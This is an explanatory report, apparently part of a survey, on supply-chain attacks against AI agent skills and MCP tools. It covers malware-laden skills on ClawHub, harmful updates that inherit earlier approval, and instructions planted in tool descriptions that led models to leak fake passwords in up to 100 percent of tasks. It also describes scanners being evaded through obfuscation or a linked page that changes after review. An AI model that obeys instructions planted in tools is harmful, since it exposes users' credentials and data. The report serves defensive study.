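The best-documented case of skills that were harmful from publication is a wave of malware on the ClawHub marketplace in early 2026, which included the ClawHavoc campaign mentioned earlier. According to Snyk, daily submissions of new skills rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 in early February. Publishing a skill required only a file of instructions and a GitHub account at least a week old. ClawHub did not review skills or require them to be signed.

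VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes the most prolific publisher it found, an account called hightower6eu. By 2 February, VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from this account and judged all of them malicious. The account presented them as tools for analysing cryptocurrencies, tracking finances, studying social media and installing updates. One, called "Yahoo Finance", came with instructions for the user to download and run another program first.

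On Windows, that program was a trojan, which is malware disguised as legitimate software. On a Mac, the instructions led to a variant of Atomic Stealer, a known program that steals passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The skill's own files contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged them. VirusTotal identified the attack by having a language model summarise what would happen if someone followed the instructions.

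Snyk found other publishers working in similar ways. It traced more than 40 skills with the same pattern to a second account, and a third account specialised in cryptocurrency trading. Bitdefender, another security vendor, saw malicious behaviour in about 17 percent of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first week of February, and found that attackers often copied and republished malicious skills. Its *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* identifies cryptocurrency skills as the most abused.

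When Snyk published its audit on 5 February, users could still install 8 of the 76 skills it had confirmed as malicious. OpenClaw then partnered with VirusTotal, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. As a result, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, ClawHub began to scan skills with VirusTotal and its own system, ClawScan, and to block downloads of those flagged as malicious.

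These checks did not stop every malicious skill. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them. *MalSkills* reports that reviewers confirmed 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on ClawHub and two other marketplaces that also run security checks.

### Why the campaign's totals differ

Reports give very different totals for malicious OpenClaw skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit the first report of a coordinated campaign to the research group OpenSourceMalware, which listed more than 30 skills. Koc and colleagues cite the ClawHavoc audit by the security vendor Koi Research, which found 341 and later 824. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered a report by the security vendor Acronis.

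| Total | Who counted | When | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 | OpenSourceMalware | February 2026 | Skills in the first reported campaign |
| 314 | VirusTotal | 2 February 2026 | Skills from one account |
| 76 | Snyk | 5 February 2026 | Skills that staff confirmed by hand |
| 341 | Koi Research | First audit | Malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub |
| 824 | Koi Research | Later update | The same audit, extended as ClawHub grew |
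| 206 | Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | Skills still public with a malicious verdict |
| More than 575 | Acronis, in Pogorelec | November 2026 | OpenClaw skills that delivered malware |

Adding these totals would count many skills more than once, because several vendors examined the same marketplace in the same weeks. The largest total, 824, is an update of the earlier count of 341. Snyk scanned more skills than Koi but reported a much smaller total, because it included only cases that its staff had time to confirm. The count of 206 excludes skills that ClawHub had already deleted, but includes skills that broke ClawHub's rules without attacking the people who installed them. The totals count skills, so they do not show how many people lost passwords or money.

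Koi's first audit implies that about 12 percent of the skills on ClawHub were malicious at the time. By the end of May, the share was 0.3 percent, according to the marketplace's own verdicts. Removals and blocking account for some of that fall, but the number of listed skills had also grown more than twentyfold. That growth would have reduced the share to about 0.5 percent even if all 341 malicious skills had stayed online.

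## What happens when approved code is replaced by a harmful version?

A scan covers only the version of a tool's code that was scanned. The publisher can release different code the next day, and the host will usually run it under the permission the user gave to the old version. Kan and colleagues call this the tool update gap.

A harmful version can keep the original's approval because hosts attach a permission to a tool's name. Suppose a user reads the text cleaner's five lines of code and tells the host to allow `clean_text` from now on. A month later the publisher releases a second version, which the host picks up when it next restarts the server or reconnects to it. The tool's name, description and input schema haven't changed, so the host applies the stored permission, although nobody has looked at the new code. Asking the user before every call wouldn't reveal the change, since the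 prompt looks the same for both versions.

An attacker therefore only needs control of one tool's releases, with no access to the host, the model or the user's requests. Attackers have exploited the same trust in updates to conventional software, and Kan and colleagues cite two cases. In 2018, someone who had taken over maintenance of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, added code to steal cryptocurrency. A backdoor found in 2024 in the Linux compression library XZ Utils was added by someone who had spent about two years earning trust as a maintainer.

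### The test on seven hosts

In their November 2026 paper, Kan and colleagues tested this kind of replacement on Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. The user always asked for a cleaned copy of a text document. The first version of the cleaning tool was harmless. The researchers then used each host's normal way of loading tools to switch it to a second version. This version had the same name, description and input schema, and it still cleaned the text, but its handler also did one of three harmful things: it sent a file of fake passwords to a receiver, placed the order at a test service described earlier, or overwrote a research note with text the researchers specified. Everything stayed on the researchers' own machine.

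They counted an attack as successful only if the passwords arrived, the order existed or the note contained the specified text, regardless of what the agent reported. They scored the user's task separately, by whether the agent's final reply contained the complete cleaned document. They ran five rounds of 20 tasks for each combination of host and goal, for a total of 2,100. All of these used the model GLM-5.3-Flash, so the Claude Code results are for Anthropic's host running another company's model.

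The updated code achieved its harmful goal in all but two of the 2,100 tasks. Users still received their cleaned text in 99.6 percent of tasks, so they would have had no reason to suspect anything.

The 100 percent result is not very surprising, because code inside a handler runs whenever the handler runs, and the user had asked for what the tool does. The more important result is that on all seven hosts the new code could run under the permission granted to the old code. Where a host asked for confirmation of a single call, the researchers' test program gave it, as a user who wanted clean text would probably have done. The researchers triggered every update themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often hosts adopt new versions unprompted.

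To test what an attacker gains by waiting until after approval, they also submitted the harmful version for approval at the start. They had added a review step in which a language model read the tool's code before its first use. The review blocked the harmful code in all 105 rounds, whereas almost the same attack nearly always worked as an update. The hosts do not include this review step by default, and where nobody reviews a tool at admission, an attacker gains little by waiting.

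### Harmful code compared with harmful instructions

An update can also leave the handler harmless and add instructions to the tool's description. Kan and colleagues tested this too, using descriptions containing instructions for the model to make an extra call. Of the attacks they compared with harmful code, this was the strongest, succeeding in 20.2 percent of tasks.

| Harmful goal | Success with code in the handler | Success with instructions in the description |
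|---|---|---|
| Send the fake passwords to a receiver | 99.9% | 29.4% |
| Place an order at the test service | 99.9% | 16.7% |
| Overwrite the note with the specified text | 100% | 14.4% |

The last figure understates the damage because the researchers counted some unauthorised changes as failed attacks. Following the instructions, the model changed the note in 42.4 percent of tasks, but it often filled the note with the cleaned document instead of the specified text. If every unauthorised change counted as a success, the average for instructions would be 29.5 percent.

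The average also hides very large differences between hosts. The same model, given the same kind of instructions, made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code but never in OpenCode. Kan and colleagues suspect that the hosts' standing prompts affect whether a model treats such instructions as part of the normal procedure for using a tool.

A more careful model can also protect its user from harmful instructions, but not from harmful code. In Claude Code, the instructions to send the passwords succeeded in 100 percent of tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash, 49 percent with Qwen-3.8-27B, and 29 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They succeeded in none when the researchers switched on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning mode. In the same four settings, harmful code in the handler succeeded in 99, 99, 96 and 100 percent of tasks.

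The paper's abstract gives lower averages for the code attack, 97.6 percent for the harmful goal and 95.9 percent for the user's task. These figures match an average over all 42 combinations in the main experiment and the additional runs with other models. The figure for the user's task also uses a stricter standard, which requires that the agent called the tool once with the right input. Across the 42 combinations, the attack through instructions succeeded in about 12.5 percent of tasks.

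On four of the hosts, the researchers repeated the code attack with two other tools, one that calculates statistics from a table and one that creates calendar files. The attack worked in every combination of host, tool and goal, though not in every task. The lowest success rate was 60 percent, for the statistics tool in Claude Code when the goal was to place an order. In the 33 failures that the researchers traced for the note-changing goal, the model had sent the table in a broken format, so the handler stopped before it calculated the statistics or ran the harmful operation.

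### Can a host tell a harmful update from an honest one?

Kan and colleagues then tried three defences on the same updates. The simplest compares the new file with the approved one. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, so a host that requires a match must block every update, including urgent repairs, until someone approves it. The researchers instead used TLSH, a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the file changes slightly. The host accepts the update if the distance *d* between the old and new fingerprints is below a threshold *t*.

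No threshold *t* separates the 3 harmful updates they measured from the 40 honest ones, of which 20 were small edits and 20 added features. The harmful updates had distances of 145, 156 and 233. The honest ones ranged from 1 to 221, and every added feature had a distance of at least 173. To accept all the honest updates, a host needs a threshold above 221, which also lets in the harmful updates at 145 and 156. To block all three harmful updates, it needs a threshold of 145 or lower, which rejects 22 of the 40 honest ones, including every added feature.

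Setting a TLSH threshold is harder for real software. Among 18 past updates to MCP servers from Amazon Web Services and GitHub, one changed its file so much that a threshold high enough to accept it would also accept all three harmful updates. The researchers also made harmful variants of two real servers with TLSH distances of only 9 and 3. The distances can be this small because TLSH measures how much of a file has changed, and a few added lines can be enough to leak a password.

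The second defence is to have a language model read each update before the host runs it. The reviewer, which combined Cisco's MCP Scanner with GLM-5.3-Flash, rejected 98.3 percent of the harmful updates when their code was readable, and it accepted all 100 readable harmless versions. When the researchers obscured the code, the reviewer rejected only 6.7 percent of the harmful updates, and the attack succeeded in 85.0 percent of tasks.

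Companies also obscure code to protect their intellectual property, so a host that refused all obscured code would refuse some honest packages. The researchers tested two other scanners, SkillFortify and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, on 3 harmful and 20 honest packages, each in a readable and an obscured form. Each scanner rejected every package in one form and accepted every package in the other. Neither distinguished harmful packages from honest ones, although three harmful packages are a small sample.

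The third defence runs the updated tool in isolation and monitors what it does. In the main test, this runtime audit raised an alarm for all 30 runs of harmful versions and for none of the 30 runs of honest ones. Obscuring the code made no difference, because the audit does not depend on understanding the tool's source.

An audit can only detect behaviour that occurs during the audit. In separate tests, the auditor missed harmful behaviour that its test runs did not trigger. It approved one such update in all ten audits, and the update then caused harm in all ten ordinary runs. Auditing each tool under more conditions would catch more of these cases, but would take longer. Audits in a further test averaged 113 seconds, against about 18 seconds for a code review, though this comparison is rough because the review times came from earlier runs. Each audit or review cost less than one US cent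 in model fees, so time is the greater obstacle.

The researchers got these results with tools they wrote themselves, using small files and simple tasks. The results show that a host cannot safely rely on any one of the three checks alone, but not how often real publishers release harmful updates.

### A skill whose linked page changed

The best-documented field test is the skill mentioned earlier, which the security company Air Security (AIR) built to depend on an outside web page and disclosed in June 2026. The skill, `brand-landingpage`, offered to interview the user briefly and then create a web page for their brand with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR published it through a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026).

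The skill referred the agent to a documentation page that AIR controlled. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR changed the page after every scanner it tried had marked the skill as safe, and the new content only collected the user's email address. By AIR's count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts.

AIR sells security products for agents, so it benefits from alarming results. However, Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, independently reconstructed the case from the submission, the review and the skill's file, all still visible on the code-hosting site GitHub. Hoppe found no malicious line in the file. Its instructions were the sort a competent author would write for a new development kit, except that the documentation address belonged to AIR rather than Google. A reviewer could have noticed this only by knowing where Google keeps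 its tool. The file was still online on 23 September, three months after AIR publicly explained what it was.

Hoppe's reconstruction confirms how the skill passed review, but the figure of 26,000 agents comes only from AIR. AIR later wrote that it had "seized control" of these agents, which is a strong term for collecting email addresses. The agents followed a harmless instruction from a page they had been told to trust. Some might have refused a plainly dangerous instruction, but an attacker would not need all 26,000 to comply.

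Even a user who had pinned the skill to the reviewed version would have been exposed, because only the linked page changed.

### Repositories and copies that turned harmful

A marketplace listing often contains only the address of a repository, the online folder where the developer keeps the code. Whoever controls that repository decides what users download, and control can pass to someone else through a sale, a stolen account or a takeover of an abandoned project. The skill's listing, name and reputation look the same after control changes.

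AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a report from September 2026, summarises the company's earlier work on such takeovers. It lists 925 skills already in use whose repositories could be taken from their maintainers, and 134,000 affected agents. AIR itself writes that the skills "were hijacked". Since it presents the takeovers as a demonstration, "affected" probably means that the agents used one of these skills, not that someone harmed their owners. Hoppe's reconstruction covers only the earlier skill, so both numbers come only from AIR.

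Criminals have used the same delay. The campaign described earlier, which Zenity Labs uncovered in the summer of 2026, began with clones of existing skills. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026), the attackers added code to steal passwords and keys only later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but Li and colleagues found that the campaign inflated its download numbers, so this figure doesn't show how many victims there were.

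The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages whose names the attackers had reserved for later use. Scanners can't detect anything harmful in a package while it is empty. Like AIR, Zenity sells security for agents, and it used the report to promote a free tool that tests skills by running them. But in this case the hosting companies, Vercel and GitHub, removed the skills in response to the findings, which is some confirmation that the problem was real.

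### When the pinned version is not what the host installs

Pinning is the usual defense against harmful updates. A reviewer reads one version of a plugin, the marketplace lists that version by its fingerprint, and every host is supposed to install only that version. On 17 September 2026, AIR reported a flaw it named Plugin4Shell, which broke pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

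All four hosts requested the pinned version, but none checked that the installed code matched it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code while the host still treated the pinned version as installed. The replacement ran with the user's access and, according to AIR, could arrive without any action by the user. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

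Because of the flaw, a company could review a plugin, pin the reviewed version, install it from a marketplace it trusted, and still receive code that nobody had reviewed. AIR argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem, because the host program resolves the pin and installs the files. An attacker still needed control of the plugin's repository, which an outsider would not have.

AIR found the flaw in May and told the four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared its report with the companies' own pages on 27 September:

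| Host | Status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's change list includes the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | The change list has no entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring the program and moved consumer users to a successor in June |

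GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins in Copilot's command-line program as unaffected by later changes to the repository. The quiet release of the Claude Code fix created a smaller problem. An administrator who uses release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have seen no reason to install this one.

The two repaired hosts now enforce pins, but this protects only pinned tools. Kan and colleagues tested Claude Code 2.1.284 and Codex CLI 0.159.3, both newer than the versions that introduced the fix. Their updated text cleaner still ran on both, under the permission the user had given to the harmless version.

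## Why do agents fail when honest tools change?

An update can break an agent's work even if nobody meant any harm. Developers add tools, reword descriptions, change default settings and move their servers. An agent that relied on the old version may then plan badly, pick the wrong tool, or make a valid call that does something the user never approved.

### How often tools change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) took a census of the official MCP Registry in August 2026, when it listed 21,643 servers, a third of its size in mid-November. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared successive versions on the three things the registry records: the server's description, its software packages, and the address of any remote server.

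| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Rewritten description | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
| Remote server moved to another internet host | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes. Most servers with a silent change had a rewritten description, which may only mean that someone fixed a typo. The 370 servers that moved to another internet host are a greater concern, because users' requests then go to a different machine and nobody tells the users. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but the registry cannot distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

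The census also misses many changes. The registry does not record which tools a server offers, so a developer can rewrite every descriptor and handler without altering the listing. Of the servers with recorded changes, at least half changed on the day they first appeared, so a review at installation may already be out of date.

Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for weaknesses, such as accepting connections without a password. Servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. This is an association, and Kraishan suspects that careless development leads to both. Larger servers also had more findings, and the comparison did not adjust for the amount of code. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand and judged only 165 (56%) to be correct. The scan found no hidden instructions in any tool description, but it could only detect undisguised ones.

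### Testing agents on changed tools

Some servers stop working. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,869 remote MCP servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7 percent in the first week to 52.0 percent in the twelfth. They also traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 percent.

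To measure how such changes affect agents, the researchers built a benchmark from 123 servers with 1,272 tools. A language model wrote 201 tasks, most of which need several tools. Old versions of real servers often no longer run, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the servers' code to imitate changes they had seen real developers make. It made one kind of change per round and had to preserve what the tools could do. Twelve models attempted the tasks on both the original and changed servers, and another model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 for how well it fulfilled the task.

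| Model | Original servers | After five rounds of changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
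| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.46 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

Nine of the twelve models did worse on the changed servers. Two of the other three had scored below 4 before the change, so their scores had little room to fall. The three strongest models started with nearly equal scores, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell much less than those of the other two.

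Planning errors and errors in interpreting results each rose by about a third in these three models, but the models did not choose unsuitable tools or write malformed calls much more often than before. Adding a tool lowered the score most, by 0.96 points on average, and rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13 points, and removing arguments slightly raised it. However, the rewriting model had to move a removed tool's essential functions into another tool, so a developer who just deletes a tool could do more harm.

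Even a helpful edit to a tool's description can mislead an agent. In one task, a user wanted to see the morning's high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original description, the agent searched by city name, received all the trains and got a perfect score. The new description added that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then looked up the codes first and searched between two specific stations, so it missed trains between the cities' other stations. Its score fell to 5, although the original search still worked.

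Each benchmark run started afresh with the current tool descriptors, so the model had no old version in its context. The benchmark therefore does not show that agents keep relying on old versions of their tools. The tasks did, however, suit the original servers better, because the researchers had written them for those servers and confirmed that agents could solve them there.

A further test with 50 historical versions of real servers supports this explanation. GPT-5.4 scored 12.3 percent lower on the historical versions than on the current ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 11.7 percent lower. Here the older tools gave the worse results, which suggests that agents do worse on any version other than the one the tasks were written for. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, a 2026 position paper, notes that a harder case, in which the agent's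 memory still contains the old interface, remains untested.

Extra components helped GPT-5.4 on the changed servers. A memory of past workflows raised its score from 6.24 to 6.71, a step for reflecting on mistakes raised it to 6.60, and a separate planning step raised it to 6.52. None restored the original 7.23. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested these components only on the changed servers, so they may just make the agent better in general.

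### Later results

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these tests. The later studies of changing tools mostly use small or older models, so they are better evidence of why agents fail than of how often the newest agents fail.

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, October 2026) tested different kinds of change separately on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. On 300 tasks, changing the descriptions, for example by adding outdated examples, lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Renaming and reordering arguments lowered it by 0.7 points, and adding one similar tool lowered it by 4.7 points. The model originally had only one tool in these tasks, so adding a second made it possible to choose the wrong one.

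Adding tools did the most harm in both studies, but their results differ on the effect of changing tool descriptions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues changed the wording without changing which call was correct, and each task needed only one call. In MCPEvol-Bench, a new description could lead the agent to plan a whole task differently, as in the train ticket example.

A simple program undid most of the damage by checking each call against the tool's current schema and, if the call was invalid, giving the model the specific errors and another try. On 200 tasks from a second benchmark, the program raised accuracy from 58.0 to 80.5 percent. In a separate run, asking the model again without listing the errors raised accuracy only from 59.0 to 61.0 percent.

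The method fixed only 1 of the 11 failures that changed tools caused for Llama 4 Scout, which often left out the tool's name. GPT-4o-mini had little to recover, since the changes lowered its accuracy only from 86.5 to 84.0 percent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that automatic repair could also hide an attack in which someone adds a malicious look-alike tool, because a valid call to the wrong tool passes the check.

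### Failures without an error message

Agents cope much better with a change that produces an error than with one that produces a wrong result. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks, and made one tool call go wrong in most trials. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8 percent. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of the unaltered trials, partly because the test environments produce some errors of their own.

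Kraishan then checked whether each task ended in the same state as a normal run by the same model. Two normal runs matched only 63.3 percent of the time. When the agent received a message that a tool no longer existed, the rate fell to 39.9 percent. Renamed arguments, timeouts and wrong values had no effect that Kraishan could distinguish from ordinary variation. But this comparison covers only the environment's final state, so an agent could have given the user a wrong answer and still counted as having recovered.

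Models trained to reason at length noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions of the same models, but they changed their plans more often. Asking the agent to check every result did not improve detection.

Updates to the software a tool runs on can also cause silent errors. For example, a newer version of Python adds up decimal numbers more accurately, so a script's totals may no longer match those already stored in a company's ledger. The script still runs without an error, and a developer may ask a language model to repair it. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how well tests catch bad repairs of this kind. They wrote 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite, and ran every repair that could be assembled from a set of code fragments.

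When tests used only typical inputs, 41.0 percent of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the release notes to trigger the changed behaviour, reduced this to 6.5 percent. The benefit was less consistent when models wrote whole programs. For gpt-oss-20b, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7 to 11.4 percent. For GPT-5.6-luna, which made fewer mistakes, the share fell only from 71.3 to 48.1 percent. A maintainer who tests only everyday cases after an update can therefore miss the behaviour that changed.

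### Moving a skill to another agent

A skill can also stop working when the agent around it changes, even if the skill itself stays the same. Many hosts accept the same skill format, but that only guarantees that they can load the files. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) tests portability more usefully by checking whether the skill helps an agent complete tasks under a new framework.

Skills written by one agent can help another agent, but don't always. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) compares skills written by three agents and used by a fourth, Hermes. Without skills, Hermes completed 37.2 percent of the tasks. It completed 51.9 percent with skills from the MUSE-Autoskill system, 46.0 percent with skills from Claude Code, and 37.0 percent with skills from Codex. With skills written by people, it completed 48.0 percent.

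*ContractSkill* (2026) reports larger gains for web tasks. When a model used skills that another model had written and repaired, instead of skills it had written itself, its success rate rose from 32.6 to 80.4 percent on one benchmark and from 83.5 to 96.2 percent on another. The tasks came from the same benchmarks before and after the transfer, so the results show that the skills work with other models but don't show whether they work on unfamiliar websites. In *SkillOpt* (2026), automatically improved skills also kept some benefit when the researchers moved them to other models and hosts.

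Weaker models often benefit less from a skill. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave strong and weak models the same skills and found that the weak ones gained little and sometimes did worse than with no skill at all. To find out why, they converted each run into a sequence of labelled steps and measured how much the sequences differed:

*distance* = *cost of the cheapest alignment* ÷ (*m* + *n*)

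Here *m* and *n* are the numbers of steps in the two runs. Each step without a partner adds 1 to the alignment cost. Each pair of steps adds 0 if both labels match, and between 0.5 and 1 if they differ. In one example, two runs of five steps each had an alignment cost of 4, so their distance was 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40.

The weak models tended to leave out steps the skill did not mention, such as inspecting a file first or checking the result afterwards, but the strong model took them anyway. Lan and colleagues used these differences to rewrite the skills, adding missing steps and clarifying vague ones. The weak models' success rates rose significantly, and the strong model improved too. An author who tests a skill only on a strong model may never notice that its instructions are incomplete.

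Training in one host can also help a model less when it runs in another. *SKT* (2026) describes models trained to use skills in one host and then tested in a different one. Training in the host OpenCode raised a model's score in a second host, DeepAgents, from 4.94 to 9.29, while training in DeepAgents raised it to 13.62. About half the gain carried over (4.35 of 8.68 points).

The programmer Armin Ronacher suspects that something similar affects Anthropic's recent models. According to Willison (2026), he thinks training on Claude Code's file-editing tool makes these models more likely to misuse the editing tools of other hosts, such as Pi. Ronacher explains that a provider can block output that breaks a tool's schema while the model is generating it. Without that check, the model relies only on its training to follow the schema.

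### When a valid call changes its meaning

Even if the model understands the current tool and forms a correct call, a change before the call runs can alter its effect. Kim and Kang demonstrated this with GitHub's MCP server, which can create repositories. Suppose a user wants a private repository, and the model makes this call:

```json
{
  "name": "create_repository",
  "arguments": { "name": "project-x" }
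}
```

The call contains no privacy setting. A missing setting means private in version 1.4 of the server but public in version 1.3. A model working from version 1.4's descriptor is right to leave the setting out, but if its call reaches a copy running version 1.3, the server creates a public repository. Both versions are honest and accept the call, and the text the user approved has not changed.

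A call can reach an older version if the operator withdraws a faulty release while the user is deciding whether to approve the call. This can also happen during an update, when large services run old and new copies side by side. Kim and Kang set up two copies of each version behind a program that distributed calls among them at random. Whenever a call formed for version 1.4 reached version 1.3, it produced a request to create a public repository. They recorded the requests locally, so they did not create any repositories.

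Kim and Kang call this failure schema-epoch drift. A schema epoch is the combination of a descriptor, the handler behind it, and the settings that affect what the handler does. Drift occurs when the model forms a call in one epoch and the call runs in another, where it has a different effect on security. An attacker who controls only the routing of calls could cause drift without writing any harmful code.

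The model could prevent the GitHub mistake by always stating that the repository should be private. But it would need to know which of the settings it leaves out might change, and some changes involve no setting at all. In the read-only mode of DBHub, a server for working with databases, version 0.22.2 let a certain call change the database, while version 0.22.6 refuses the same call. The relevant descriptors are identical in both versions.

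Drift also occurred in a test with a commercial model and host, GPT-5.6-sol running in Codex. The model prepared a call to a test tool without naming a recipient. While the call waited for permission, Kim and Kang changed the tool's default recipient and notified the host that the tool list had changed. All 12 calls held this way went to the new recipient.

The effect of a call can change even when the tool stays the same. If a user approves deleting all database rows that match a search, more rows may match by the time the deletion runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* names this problem "stale consent" and reports tests in four simulated settings. Ordinary forms of approval let 7.8 percent of 1,377 proposed calls do more than the user had approved. A program that previewed each call's effects for approval, then checked them again just before execution, let none do so. The tests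 included tools and situations likely to cause the problem, so 7.8 percent is not an estimate of how often it happens in everyday use.

### Fixing the permitted handlers in advance

To stop schema-epoch drift, Kim and Kang propose formation-consistent dispatch. When the model forms a call, the host records which handlers may run it. Later decisions can remove a handler from that set but never add one. For each call, let *h* be the handler whose descriptor the model read, and let *S* be either empty or contain one approved successor. The set of permitted handlers starts as:

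*A*₀ = {*h*} ∪ *S*

Let *A*(*t*) be the set that remains at time *t*. For any later time *t*₂ ≥ *t*₁, the rule is:

*A*(*t*₂) ⊆ *A*(*t*₁) ⊆ *A*₀

A handler may act at time *t* only if it belongs to *A*(*t*). *h*'s successor may act only after *h* has fully retired, and a brief loss of connection does not count as retirement. If no permitted handler is available, the call fails, and the model must form a new call under the current descriptor.

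To decide whether a successor is suitable, the system compares what it could do with what the user approved:

*actual effects* ⊆ *predicted effects* ⊆ *approved effects*

In the GitHub example, the approved effect is creating a private repository named `project-x`. Version 1.3 would make the repository public if the call leaves out the privacy setting, so it can be a successor only for a call that explicitly asks for a private repository. Whether a version is a successor must therefore be decided for each call rather than for a whole release.

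Kim and Kang compared this rule with simpler ones on six calls formed under version 1.4. Three specified a private repository and three left the setting out. They then retired version 1.4, so that only version 1.3 could run the calls.

| Policy | Explicitly private calls completed | Calls without the setting completed | Calls that needed new approval | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
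| Pin each call to its exact version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Reject the other release for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Approve the other release for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

Pinning was safe but stopped three harmless calls. Blanket approval completed all six calls, including the three that had become dangerous. Formation-consistent dispatch distinguished the harmless calls from the dangerous ones. These six prepared calls illustrate the rule, but they cannot show how much work it would save in practice.

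The timing of the approval also matters. In another test, version 1.5 could safely replace version 1.4. If the record listed version 1.5 when the model formed the call, the call ran in all three trials. If the same approval arrived later, the system refused the old call all three times, although newly formed calls could use version 1.5. Although the replacement was safe, accepting the later approval would have let the old call run on a handler that nobody had authorised for it. Kim and Kang acknowledge that a company could instead agree in advance to any future handler whose effects stay within the approved limits.

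The guarantee depends on several trusted parts:

| Trusted part | What it must do |
|---|---|
| The host and its stored records | Preserve the original descriptor, arguments and list of permitted handlers |
| The gateway, which passes calls to servers, and its list of handlers | Verify each handler's identity and coordinate calls with updates |
| The final check before the call takes effect | Confirm that the selected handler is the one about to act |
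| The clock and the service that settles uncertain outcomes | Apply expiry dates and withdrawn approvals in the right order, and retire handlers safely |
| The people who register and review handlers | Describe each handler's settings and possible effects correctly |

The last row is probably the hardest to achieve on a large scale. Predicting a handler's effects requires people to write and review a profile of the relevant code. Kim and Kang wrote profiles for four tools and applied them to 32 official releases. The profiles worked without changes on 29 releases, but the other three had altered their code too much and needed manual review. Few of the thousands of small servers in the registry are likely to get this much attention. Without a profile or a manual review, the system can still enforce the exact version, but it cannot approve a successor.

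The checks added less than a millisecond per call on a single machine and about 10 milliseconds in a version spread over three virtual machines. With 32 simultaneous requests, the three-machine version handled 62.7 percent as many calls as an unprotected one. If the shared list of handlers becomes unavailable, the system stops sending calls.

The rule protects only calls that are already waiting when a tool changes. New calls use the new version, so someone still has to decide whether an old approval should cover an update that lets the tool do more, and check whether the tool still behaves as it did when the user approved it.

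### Updating only at safe points

Programmers faced a similar problem long before AI agents, when they needed to update programs that had to keep running. Kim and Kang cite Kitsune, a 2014 system for updating C programs. Its users mark safe points in their code where an update may take effect. A typical safe point is the start of the program's main loop, between requests.

Formation-consistent dispatch uses a related technique called draining. The old handler accepts no new calls, finishes those it has started, and then retires. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether a call took effect, the old handler keeps draining until someone determines whether it did. Otherwise, a replacement might repeat the call and, for example, make the same payment twice.

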